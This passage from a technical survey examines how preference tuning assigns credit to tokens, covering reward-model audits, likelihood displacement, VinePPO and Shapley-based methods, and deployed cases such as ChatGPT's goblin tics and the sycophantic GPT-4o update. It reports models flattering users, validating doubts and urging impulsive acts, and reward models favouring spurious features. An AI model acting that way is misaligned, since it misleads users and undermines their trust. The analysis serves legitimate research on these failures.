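Agreement with the user poses a similar problem. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal representations, a method that had reduced the biases for length, hedging and position. The method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The reward models apparently represent harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way.

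### Scoring every single-token answer

The audits so far test features that researchers already suspected. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected ones. They used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Gemma.

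Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one based on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". It also ranked "sonder" highly, a word for the realisation that every stranger's life is as complex as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The model based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

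Both also placed words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues say this is probably because these words appear more often in rejected or unsafe training examples. If so, training assigns these words part of the penalty for the hostile text around them, and they still score low when they appear alone.

The team also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between two items at a time from more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and people. Ignoring ties, two reward models would put a random pair in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, and a reward model would agree with the website's visitors about 65 per cent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.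 The disagreement between models is the firmer result, because the visitors weren't a representative sample.

When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead of the best, many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other. When they asked for the best thing, scores usually distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones. When they asked for the worst, this pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues worry that asking raters which response is better, and never which is worse, leaves reward models less precise about bad responses.

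Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative the words were, this held in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, eight for "worst" and two for "best". The researchers suspect that the preference comes from the language model each reward model was built from. Some odd preferences found in an audit may therefore come from pretraining rather than from mistaken credit during preference training. Reward models train on full responses, so these rankings of single-token answers can't show what the same words add to a long answer.

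### Where in a response tuning acts

Reward models score whole texts, but a tuned model can be compared token by token with the model it was tuned from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

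The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Changing the first few tokens was nearly enough to make the model refuse. Once a policy reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning has almost no samples with harmful openings from which to teach it to recover from them.

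This concentration may be correct credit assignment. If replacing the opening would change the whole answer, the opening should receive much of the credit under the policy that generated it. The problem is that the models learned little at the later tokens themselves. The chat models had also received supervised training on example refusals, so preference fine-tuning may explain only part of the pattern.

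How far into a response the training has an effect also depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly ordinary DPO and a version that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected responses. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so ordinary DPO did affect later tokens, but much less strongly.

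### Token credit that shifts during training

The tokens that receive the most credit can change during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 samples and recorded the implicit token rewards in 200 other samples at 15 points in the run. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the reward. Of the tokens in the top fifth early in training, 56 per cent were still there at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

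Se-DPO, the method they propose, gives tokens different weights in the DPO loss. A small network calculates each weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The weights change throughout training. In a separate Se-DPO run, only 33.6 per cent of the tokens with the highest weights early on were still in the top fifth at the end.

Some of this movement is probably noise. Implicit rewards start at zero, so small accidental changes can determine the early ranking. Rewards fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which punctuation and line breaks received large implicit rewards, and they attribute this to measuring too early. Competition between tokens for a shared margin could also be the cause. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these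 explanations.

Performance improved more when the weights kept changing than when they were fixed early. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO won 29.6 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Fixing the weights soon after the start raised this to only 30.1 per cent, while letting them keep changing raised it to 34.2 per cent.

An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 40.8 to 50.6 per cent. Its responses also became about a fifth longer, but most of the gain remained after a correction for length. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades each answer separately, the model's score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why these results conflict. A method that strengthens the model's existing credit assignments does not distinguish causal tokens from spurious ones, so it could amplify either.

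### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, and this gap can widen while both become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses become less probable on average even though the loss has fallen. The paper calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

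To rule out complicated causes, researchers trained three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. The probability of the preferred token still fell, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of it moved to harmless variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, rose.

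The explanation lies in how a model represents tokens. Each token z has a vector W_z, and its logit is the product of this vector with the model's representation of the text so far. One DPO step moves that representation along W_preferred − W_rejected, so the logit of every token changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_preferred − W_rejected)

In an invented example, the first component of each vector stands for negation and the second for being a short, common reply. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1.5, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1). The logit of "No" then rises by 0.5 units and that of "Never" falls by 0.75, as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.5. "No" therefore becomes more likely relative to "Never" but less likely relative to "Yes".

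In this example, the update credits the properties that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. Both answers are negative, so the pair contains no evidence for negation, and "Yes" has more of the distinguishing properties than "No" does. A pair of very similar responses can thus leave the most important feature uncredited.

The effect also appears in longer responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are, and used it to identify the pairs most responsible. Removing those pairs prevented the drop.

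Likelihood displacement can also give good tokens negative implicit rewards. If a preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, its token rewards have a negative sum, even though training favoured it over the rejected response.

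## Cases from deployed chatbots

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, a new model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then began checking the model for verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find them especially alarming at the time.

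The habit grew again with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI traced most of it to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The Nerdy setting instructed the model to be playful, passionate about science and never too serious. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

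The instruction explained part of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI took responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others from the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI also found that mentions of the creatures grew over the course of training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it, even though the reward applied only when the instruction was present.

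OpenAI inferred from these measurements that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, and that the habit had spread from Nerdy to the rest of the model's writing. The first inference is not quite secure, because responses with a goblin may also have been wittier or more playful, and the reward may have favored that style rather than the goblins. Replacing each goblin with an ordinary comparison and scoring the response again would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

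Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit could explain the equal growth, because it multiplies the word's probability by nearly the same factor in every context. Adding 0.7 turns 1 in 1,000 into about 2 in 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 into about 2 in 100,000. If the Nerdy reward changed parameters that the model uses for all prompts, mentions of goblins would increase by a similar factor everywhere. However, any other reward that changed the same parameters would produce the same pattern, so equal growth alone does not identify the Nerdy reward as the source.

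OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded responses contain the word "goblin", the model then writes it more often, and some of its responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning. That stage raises the probability of every token in an example, so "goblin" in an otherwise good answer is reinforced along with the rest. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but did not report how many came from earlier models or how much they increased the model's use of these words.

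OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less. The drop shows the effect of the personality's instruction, since the model had already learned the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

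Nobody has explained why the model overused the word "goblin" in particular. A score can only reinforce what a model already writes, so the model must have used the word before scoring reinforced it. OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit it learned apparently covered more than one word but did not extend to animals in general.

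A creature's name is easier to detect than wit, and in the experiments with planted features, exact markers often had a strong effect. This could explain why a concrete marker absorbed the credit for playfulness, but not why the marker was this particular creature. That may have depended on chance events early in training. If so, repeating the training with different random samples might have led to a different marker, such as wizards.

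### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

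OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

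Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In an invented example, the primary signal deducts 1 point for a flattering response, and each of two new signals adds 0.6. With only one new signal, flattery still gets a net penalty of 0.4 points and training discourages it, but with both, it gets a net reward of 0.2 points and training encourages it.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in that reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight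 to the positive test results and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed all of the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them was responsible.

Users probably rewarded agreement directly in this case. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and a person who presses thumbs-up after a compliment may well be approving of the compliment itself. If so, the training may have correctly assigned credit to a feature that OpenAI did not want. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because OpenAI has not published how often agreeable responses got a thumbs-up.

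Some of the tendency may also have existed before preference tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 saved checkpoints from 30 series of open models. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's verdict themselves (for example, that this was wrong) and then had the user confidently say it was acceptable. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after this reply than after a neutral remark.

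In most model series, models already reversed their answers under pressure before post-training, the stage that includes preference tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of a reversal rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late pretraining stage whose data included instructions. Post-training then changed it by at most about 0.15, lowering it in one version of the model and raising it in another. Across 29 series, the median absolute change from the base model to the released one was 0.11.

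Post-training had much more influence on which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu-3 8B, the model's behaviour without pressure predicted part of this pattern. Adding its own checkpoint after preference tuning as a predictor removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while adding a different model trained from the same base removed 19 per cent. These tests concern verdicts, not flattery, and don't include GPT-4o, but they show that a model can be sycophantic without having learned to give way from its raters.

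### "Delve", "nuanced" and other overused words

The words "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and identified 21 words that had become more common and that ChatGPT also tends to overuse. These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text did not seem to explain why ChatGPT uses them so often. They were also not especially common in any regional variety of English that Juzek and Ward checked, which counts against the popular idea that "delve" came from the raters' dialect.

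Juzek and Ward's first experiment on whether people prefer the words that language models overuse was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the opening sentence. They tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, one from before post-training (Base) and one from after it (Instruct), continue 9,853 half-finished abstracts. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the human originals.

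To test whether raters could have caused this, the researchers had Instruct write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half for careless or incomplete answers. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

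Training can enlarge a preference of this size. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points. The policy that best balances score against the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(lead/β). With β = 0.1, the version with the suspect words becomes about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other. This calculated increase from a single round is much smaller than the more than 80-fold increase in "nuanced", but another round of training from the tuned model could multiply the odds again.

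People chose the wordier-sounding version of a pair only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had begun to stand out, but they noticed the difference only after the experiment. If earlier raters also disliked the word, chatbots must have learned to use it because it appeared alongside something those raters liked, or learned it in another stage of training.

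Comparing Base with Instruct can't separate these explanations, because Instruct had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers consider supervised fine-tuning an unlikely source, since no earlier work had linked it to overused words. A later case weakens this argument, because supervised fine-tuning introduced an overused word and preference training then made it less frequent. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then asked each saved training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B the same question about 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity", but the model gave that answer 14 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7 per cent after DPO, and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

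### "Not X, but Y"

Readers also associate chatbots with sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies this habit in English, attributes it partly to preference tuning but acknowledges that this is an extrapolation from studies of single words. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Mandarin, in which five commercial models used the equivalent construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Slightly more than half of the uses were correct but unnecessary, for example because they rejected a view that nobody had expressed.

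The team then rewrote "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X", which changes only the order. Excluding ties, three of five open reward models scored the original higher in 68 to 77 per cent of the unnecessary cases. A fourth slightly favoured the original, and the fifth favoured the rewritten version. This is better evidence of a direct reward than the goblin audit, because the responses differed in so little else. It doesn't show that the commercial models learned from reward models with the same preference.

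The construction also became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five families of open models tested, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In those two families' preference data, preferred answers were 15 and 27 per cent more likely than rejected ones to contain it. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints still used it at most about half as often as people do, so training made it more frequent without reproducing the commercial models' overuse.

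### Habits of newer models

Reports on models released in 2026 rarely test what causes the models' writing habits. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 per cent less often than people did before ChatGPT, but corrected claims no one had made 12 times as often. Developers may have suppressed the best-known sign of machine writing and left others in place. The counts can't show whether suppressing one habit strengthened another.

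Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, recounts a famous bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for permission to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it answered "You're absolutely right!" A request can't be right or wrong, so the phrase no longer served its purpose. Jadhav observes that such tics usually last until the next model release.

Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains of nearly the opposite habit, needless caveats and small disagreements. Horn guesses that it comes from training against sycophancy, imitation of knowledgeable people, or a direct reward for caveats. The evidence is one user's conversations, which fit all three explanations equally well.

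Swearing is the clearest candidate for a habit from pretraining. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Vals found more swearing in models trained after July 2026, almost entirely in the reasoning they write before an answer. Runs with swearing succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, suspects that harder training tasks leave models stuck more often, and that frustrated language from their pretraining text then resurfaces.

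If a model swears only after it is already stuck, the swearing doesn't change the expected score. A reward for correct answers would then leave the habit unchanged, even though it closely accompanies failure, as with the exclamation mark added after a good choice. This follows from the policy gradient, but no one has yet tested it directly in these models.

### Control runs

OpenAI could test its explanation for the goblin mentions with four training runs from the same checkpoint. Two would include the Nerdy reward and two would not, and within each pair, one run would use fine-tuning data without creature words. Comparing the runs would show how much the reward and the reused data each contributed, and repeating them would show how much the results depended on chance. A further run could shuffle the Nerdy scores among the responses to test whether goblin mentions can increase under random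 rewards, as the Qwen model's use of code did.

Peng and colleagues propose a similar experiment for "not X, but Y". Every run would start from the same fine-tuned model, and the runs would differ only in edits to the preference pairs that contain the construction. Comparing published checkpoints takes less compute, but each stage of training changes both the data and the algorithm. If a habit grows during DPO, we can't tell from the checkpoints alone whether raters liked it or it merely accompanied the answers they preferred.

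Case reports also skew estimates of how common such habits are. People report phrases that annoy or amuse them, and a word such as "goblin" is easy to search for. A slight tendency to sound overconfident could affect far more answers without anyone reporting it.

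## Experiments that give tokens or sentences their own credit

If equal credit for every token causes misattribution, giving each part of a response its own credit should reduce it. To do this, some researchers have the model finish a response many times from different points and measure how much each part changes the expected score. Others divide the finished response's score among its parts.

### Sampling continuations with VinePPO

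*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's critic with direct sampling. It splits a solution to a maths problem into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation marks. At the start of each step, the policy receives the problem and the solution so far, and writes nine new endings. The share of correct endings is the estimated value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The new endings serve only to estimate values, and the policy trains on the original solution.

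One problem defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4). The model needed to find the x for which f(x) = 4, but wrote that it should find f(x) when x = 4. This step got an advantage of −0.6, while the later steps, which carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, got 0. GRPO would have given all these steps the same negative advantage.

The estimates can be noisy. In another solution, two harmless steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4. Each value is a difference between two points, and with nine endings at each point, its standard deviation can reach 0.24, so chance may explain part of these values.

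Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school problems (GSM8K). PPO and VinePPO used the same settings, tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated values. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several other methods that weight all tokens equally. Its lead was larger on the harder problems. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better.

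For a solution with ten equal steps, the extra sampling generates about 50 times as much text as the solution contains. But generating text is fast compared with training on it, and VinePPO doesn't need to train a critic. For the larger model, an average training step took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps, so it needed about a third less time to get there.

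The team also tested how well PPO's critic ranks steps. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 endings. For most of training, the critic picked the best step barely more often than the 20 per cent expected by chance. This agrees with the later *TPPO* result that a critic could not predict whether a step would help or hurt.

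The critic's predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in true values, which by the usual measure meant it had trained well. It could reach that figure and still be poor at comparing two next steps for the same problem if it had mainly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised common openings and was less accurate on the more varied text that followed.

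VinePPO relies on the assumption that feeding a model its earlier text restores the state it was in when it wrote that text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this assumption at tokens where the model had been close to choosing a different one. Two identical runs from the model's saved internal state disagreed on 9 to 23 per cent of the credit estimates. Feeding the text in again changed the estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than that. Averaging over nine endings and a whole step, as VinePPO does, should reduce the problem, but the result is a reason not to judge single tokens by one alternative ending each.

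### Dividing a reward model's score

The way to divide a score among tokens that takes the least computation is to use the reward model's attention. When a reward model computes its score at the end of a response, its attention layers give each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. ABC, a 2024 method, multiplies the score by these weights to get a reward for each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *S2T-RLHF* that attention may not reflect what a token contributed to the score. A token can receive attention and still have little effect on the score.

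SCAR, a method from 2025, assigns credit using Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a joint payoff. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the parts already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a reward model gives the egg answer a score of 0 without the compliment or the storage time, 0.5 with only the compliment, 1 with only the storage time, and 2 with both. The compliment adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The storage time adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.25.

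The two values add up to the full score of 2. As Zhang notes, the rule also gives equal credit to parts that contribute equally and no credit to a part that never changes the score. But a response with n parts has 2^n possible combinations, so SCAR has to estimate the values from a sample of them. Many combinations are also broken texts, unlike the reward model's training data, so its scores for them may be unreliable.

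Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy score among single tokens makes training unstable, and that sentences are a better unit because people judge claims and refusals, not isolated words. Their method, S2T-RLHF, has two stages. In the first, it deletes one word at a time from a sentence, up to three times, and rescores the response after each deletion. From the changes in score, it estimates a vector v_i for each sentence i. The vector describes which changes in the sentence's meaning affect the score, and how strongly. The method then looks for positive numbers β_i such that

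β_i · u_i = 1, where u_i = v_i · Σ_j β_j v_j

Sentence i gets the share u_i / Σ_j u_j of the score. This rule comes from bargaining theory and prevents a few influential sentences from receiving nearly all of the score. In the simplest case, where the vectors are at right angles, u_i is the length of v_i, so a sentence with three times the influence of another gets three times the share.

In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The method then scales the advantage of the whole response by these weights, within fixed limits.

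Two consequences of these formulas matter for spurious features. In the simplest case, a sentence's share depends on how strongly it affects the score, not on whether it raises or lowers it. Because no weight is negative, the probabilities of all tokens in a response also move in the same direction, so a sentence that made a good response worse still becomes more probable.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by having GPT-4o-mini choose between responses from the trained models. They measured training time on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B.

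| Method | Seconds per training step | S2T-RLHF wins and losses against it, Gemma-2-2B | S2T-RLHF wins and losses against it, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with PPO | 11.67 | 58.1% and 28.4% | 56.8% and 29.8% |
| ABC | 13.24 | 50.9% and 31.8% | 50.9% and 31.5% |
| SCAR | 26.98 | 45.6% and 35.3% | 46.3% and 35.6% |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.18 | | |

S2T-RLHF's advantage was less consistent when a larger reward model scored Gemma-2-9B's responses on five sets of prompts. It beat ordinary RLHF on all five, but lost to ABC on two sets about toxic language and to SCAR on a set of adversarial requests. The comparison also matched the methods on training steps rather than time, and ordinary RLHF could complete about 180 steps in the time S2T-RLHF needs for 100.

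Some evidence suggests that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable. In a single illustrative run with a learning rate more than three times the usual one, the training reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained steady. Under normal settings, the training objective fluctuated less with S2T-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF, but the difference was smaller than the reported spreads.

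Another of their experiments suggests that most of the improvement didn't require knowing which sentence had earned the score. When every sentence got an equal share of the score, the method still beat ordinary RLHF by 51.4 to 38.8 per cent, compared with 53.3 to 38.3 per cent with the bargaining rule.

### What a division of the score leaves in place

In the Shapley example, the compliment gets 0.75 points because the reward model scores the answer higher with it. If the rater cared only about accuracy, the compliment should get nothing. The division is correct, but it carries over the reward model's mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution can't correct a bias in the reward model and may spread it into the new token rewards. Se-DPO, which weights tokens by the model's own implicit rewards, adds no outside information either.

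Dividing the score among tokens or sentences can still help assign credit over time. If a response contains one influential sentence and ten that hardly affect the score, the influential one gets most of the update, and the others add less noise. But the influential sentence gets this credit whether it states a fact or offers a compliment.

The new endings that VinePPO samples add information about how the score would have changed after a different step. In mathematics, a program checks the final answer, so a step gets credit only if it makes a correct answer more likely. If a reward model supplied the scores, sampling more endings would only measure more precisely how much that model rewards compliments. To correct that mistake, the trainer has to learn how the judgment itself would have changed. For example, the rater could compare the same egg answer with and without "Good question!",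 or a more reliable judge could assess each sentence.

Li, He and colleagues (2024) tried the second approach in *2D-DPO*. They had GPT-4o score every sentence in a set of preference pairs for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each quality. In training, they matched the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one, and weighted the tokens by their sentences' scores. A correct sentence in a rejected response could therefore avoid the penalty that DPO would have given it.

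The gains over ordinary DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 29.4 to 30.3 per cent for Qwen2-7B and from 25.9 to 27.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B, with margins of error of about two points. The judge was a GPT-4 model related to the scorer, so a shift towards any preference the two shared would have counted as an improvement.

2D-DPO scores each sentence separately, even for clarity, but this had almost no effect on response length compared with ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, ordinary DPO lengthened Qwen2-7B's answers from 1,862 to 1,996 characters on average, and 2D-DPO lengthened them to 1,994. For Llama-3-8B, the averages after training were 1,883 with DPO and 1,884 with 2D-DPO. The longer answers may have been better, but these results give no sign that finer credit alone removes a preference for length.

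### Credit as a comparison with a stated alternative

Methods that assign credit differ in what they mean by the word. For a token or other unit u, the contrast by which Zhang measures credit is

Δ_u = E[ R(response with a) − R(response with a′) ]

Here a is what the model wrote and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution. The conditions that both versions must share include the policy that writes the rest and the judge that scores it. Changing the policy, the judge or the alternative changes the quantity. For example, the compliment has a different value when compared with a curt opening than when compared with another compliment.

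If a researcher can restore the state and run both versions, the average difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of this contrast. Estimating it from recorded data requires the stronger assumptions that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the result, and that both options sometimes occur in the same situation. Zhang therefore treats the outputs of critics, reward models and language model judges as proxies for credit until someone checks them against reruns.

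The earlier example of a hidden coin toss shows that recorded data can fail badly. The table gives two ways to fill in the unobserved rewards.

| Coin | Action taken | Its reward | Reward of the other action, first case | Reward of the other action, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, A always earns 1 and B earns 1 only on tails, so A is better by half a point on average. In the second case, B is better by half a point on average. The records are identical in both cases, so they don't determine even the sign of the credit.

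A writer's knowledge could have the same role as the coin in a set of preference pairs. If experts always open with a compliment and other writers never do, the data don't show how good an expert's answer would have been without the compliment.

The example applies differently to text that the policy has just written. The software draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text so far, so no hidden factor can influence both the draw and the quality of the rest. Each draw is therefore a randomised experiment, which is why giving every token equal credit averages out to the right contrast for the policy and the judge in use. This follows from the conditions in the survey, though Zhang doesn't apply them to GRPO this way.

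Zhang also audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. Almost all compared their method with one that spreads credit equally over a whole response, or with a similar baseline, and 39 tested what the credit method itself contributed. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget across the methods they compared. Ten repeated the training to see how much results vary between runs, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. Among the 15 papers on reasoning, only one repeated the training. The 42 papers were not a random sample, but these gaps are a good reason to distrust small gains.

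### When equal credit is enough

Methods that give every token in a response the same credit also train strong models. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, whose solutions to hard problems run to thousands of tokens, and Kazemnejad and colleagues accept that GRPO and DPO often perform well. They attribute this to PPO's poor critic, since dropping token-level credit loses little if the critic's estimates were hardly better than chance. VinePPO's results support this explanation, but the comparison with GRPO is uneven because every method trained on 64 solutions per question, while only VinePPO also got nine endings for each step of each solution. The published timings compare VinePPO only with PPO.

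According to Zhang, nobody has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on many responses whose tokens all get equal credit or on fewer responses with precise credit. Zhang expects precise credit to help more as responses get longer. Equal credit works reasonably well for a single solution because few of its tokens are critical decisions. An agent that takes 100 turns, with tool calls and hundreds of thousands of tokens, is a harder case. With equal credit, choosing the right tool counts only as much as formatting the output, and some agents trained this way have ended up repeating the same action.

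Ordinary chat responses are at the easy end of this range. They have about 500 tokens, many of them nearly forced, so they contain far fewer real choices than the 500 in the earlier example, and a training run includes many thousands of responses. If the policy writes these responses itself and still varies its openings, averaging should separate a useless compliment from a correct storage time about as well as a finer method would, though more slowly. DPO lacks this protection when it trains on text the policy didn't write.

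Averaging also can't help when the reward model itself gives a higher score for the compliment. A compliment that raises the score by 0.75 points has a positive advantage under GRPO, VinePPO and SCAR, and more precise credit may only make the policy learn it sooner.

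## Experiments that change the data or the prompt

A reward model may score compliments too highly if they usually accompanied accurate answers in its training data. Adding pairs in which a compliment makes no difference to quality might correct this. Moya and colleagues propose using ties, which are pairs of equally good responses labelled so that each wins equally often. For example, an accurate answer about eggs with "Good question!" and the same answer without it would form a tie.

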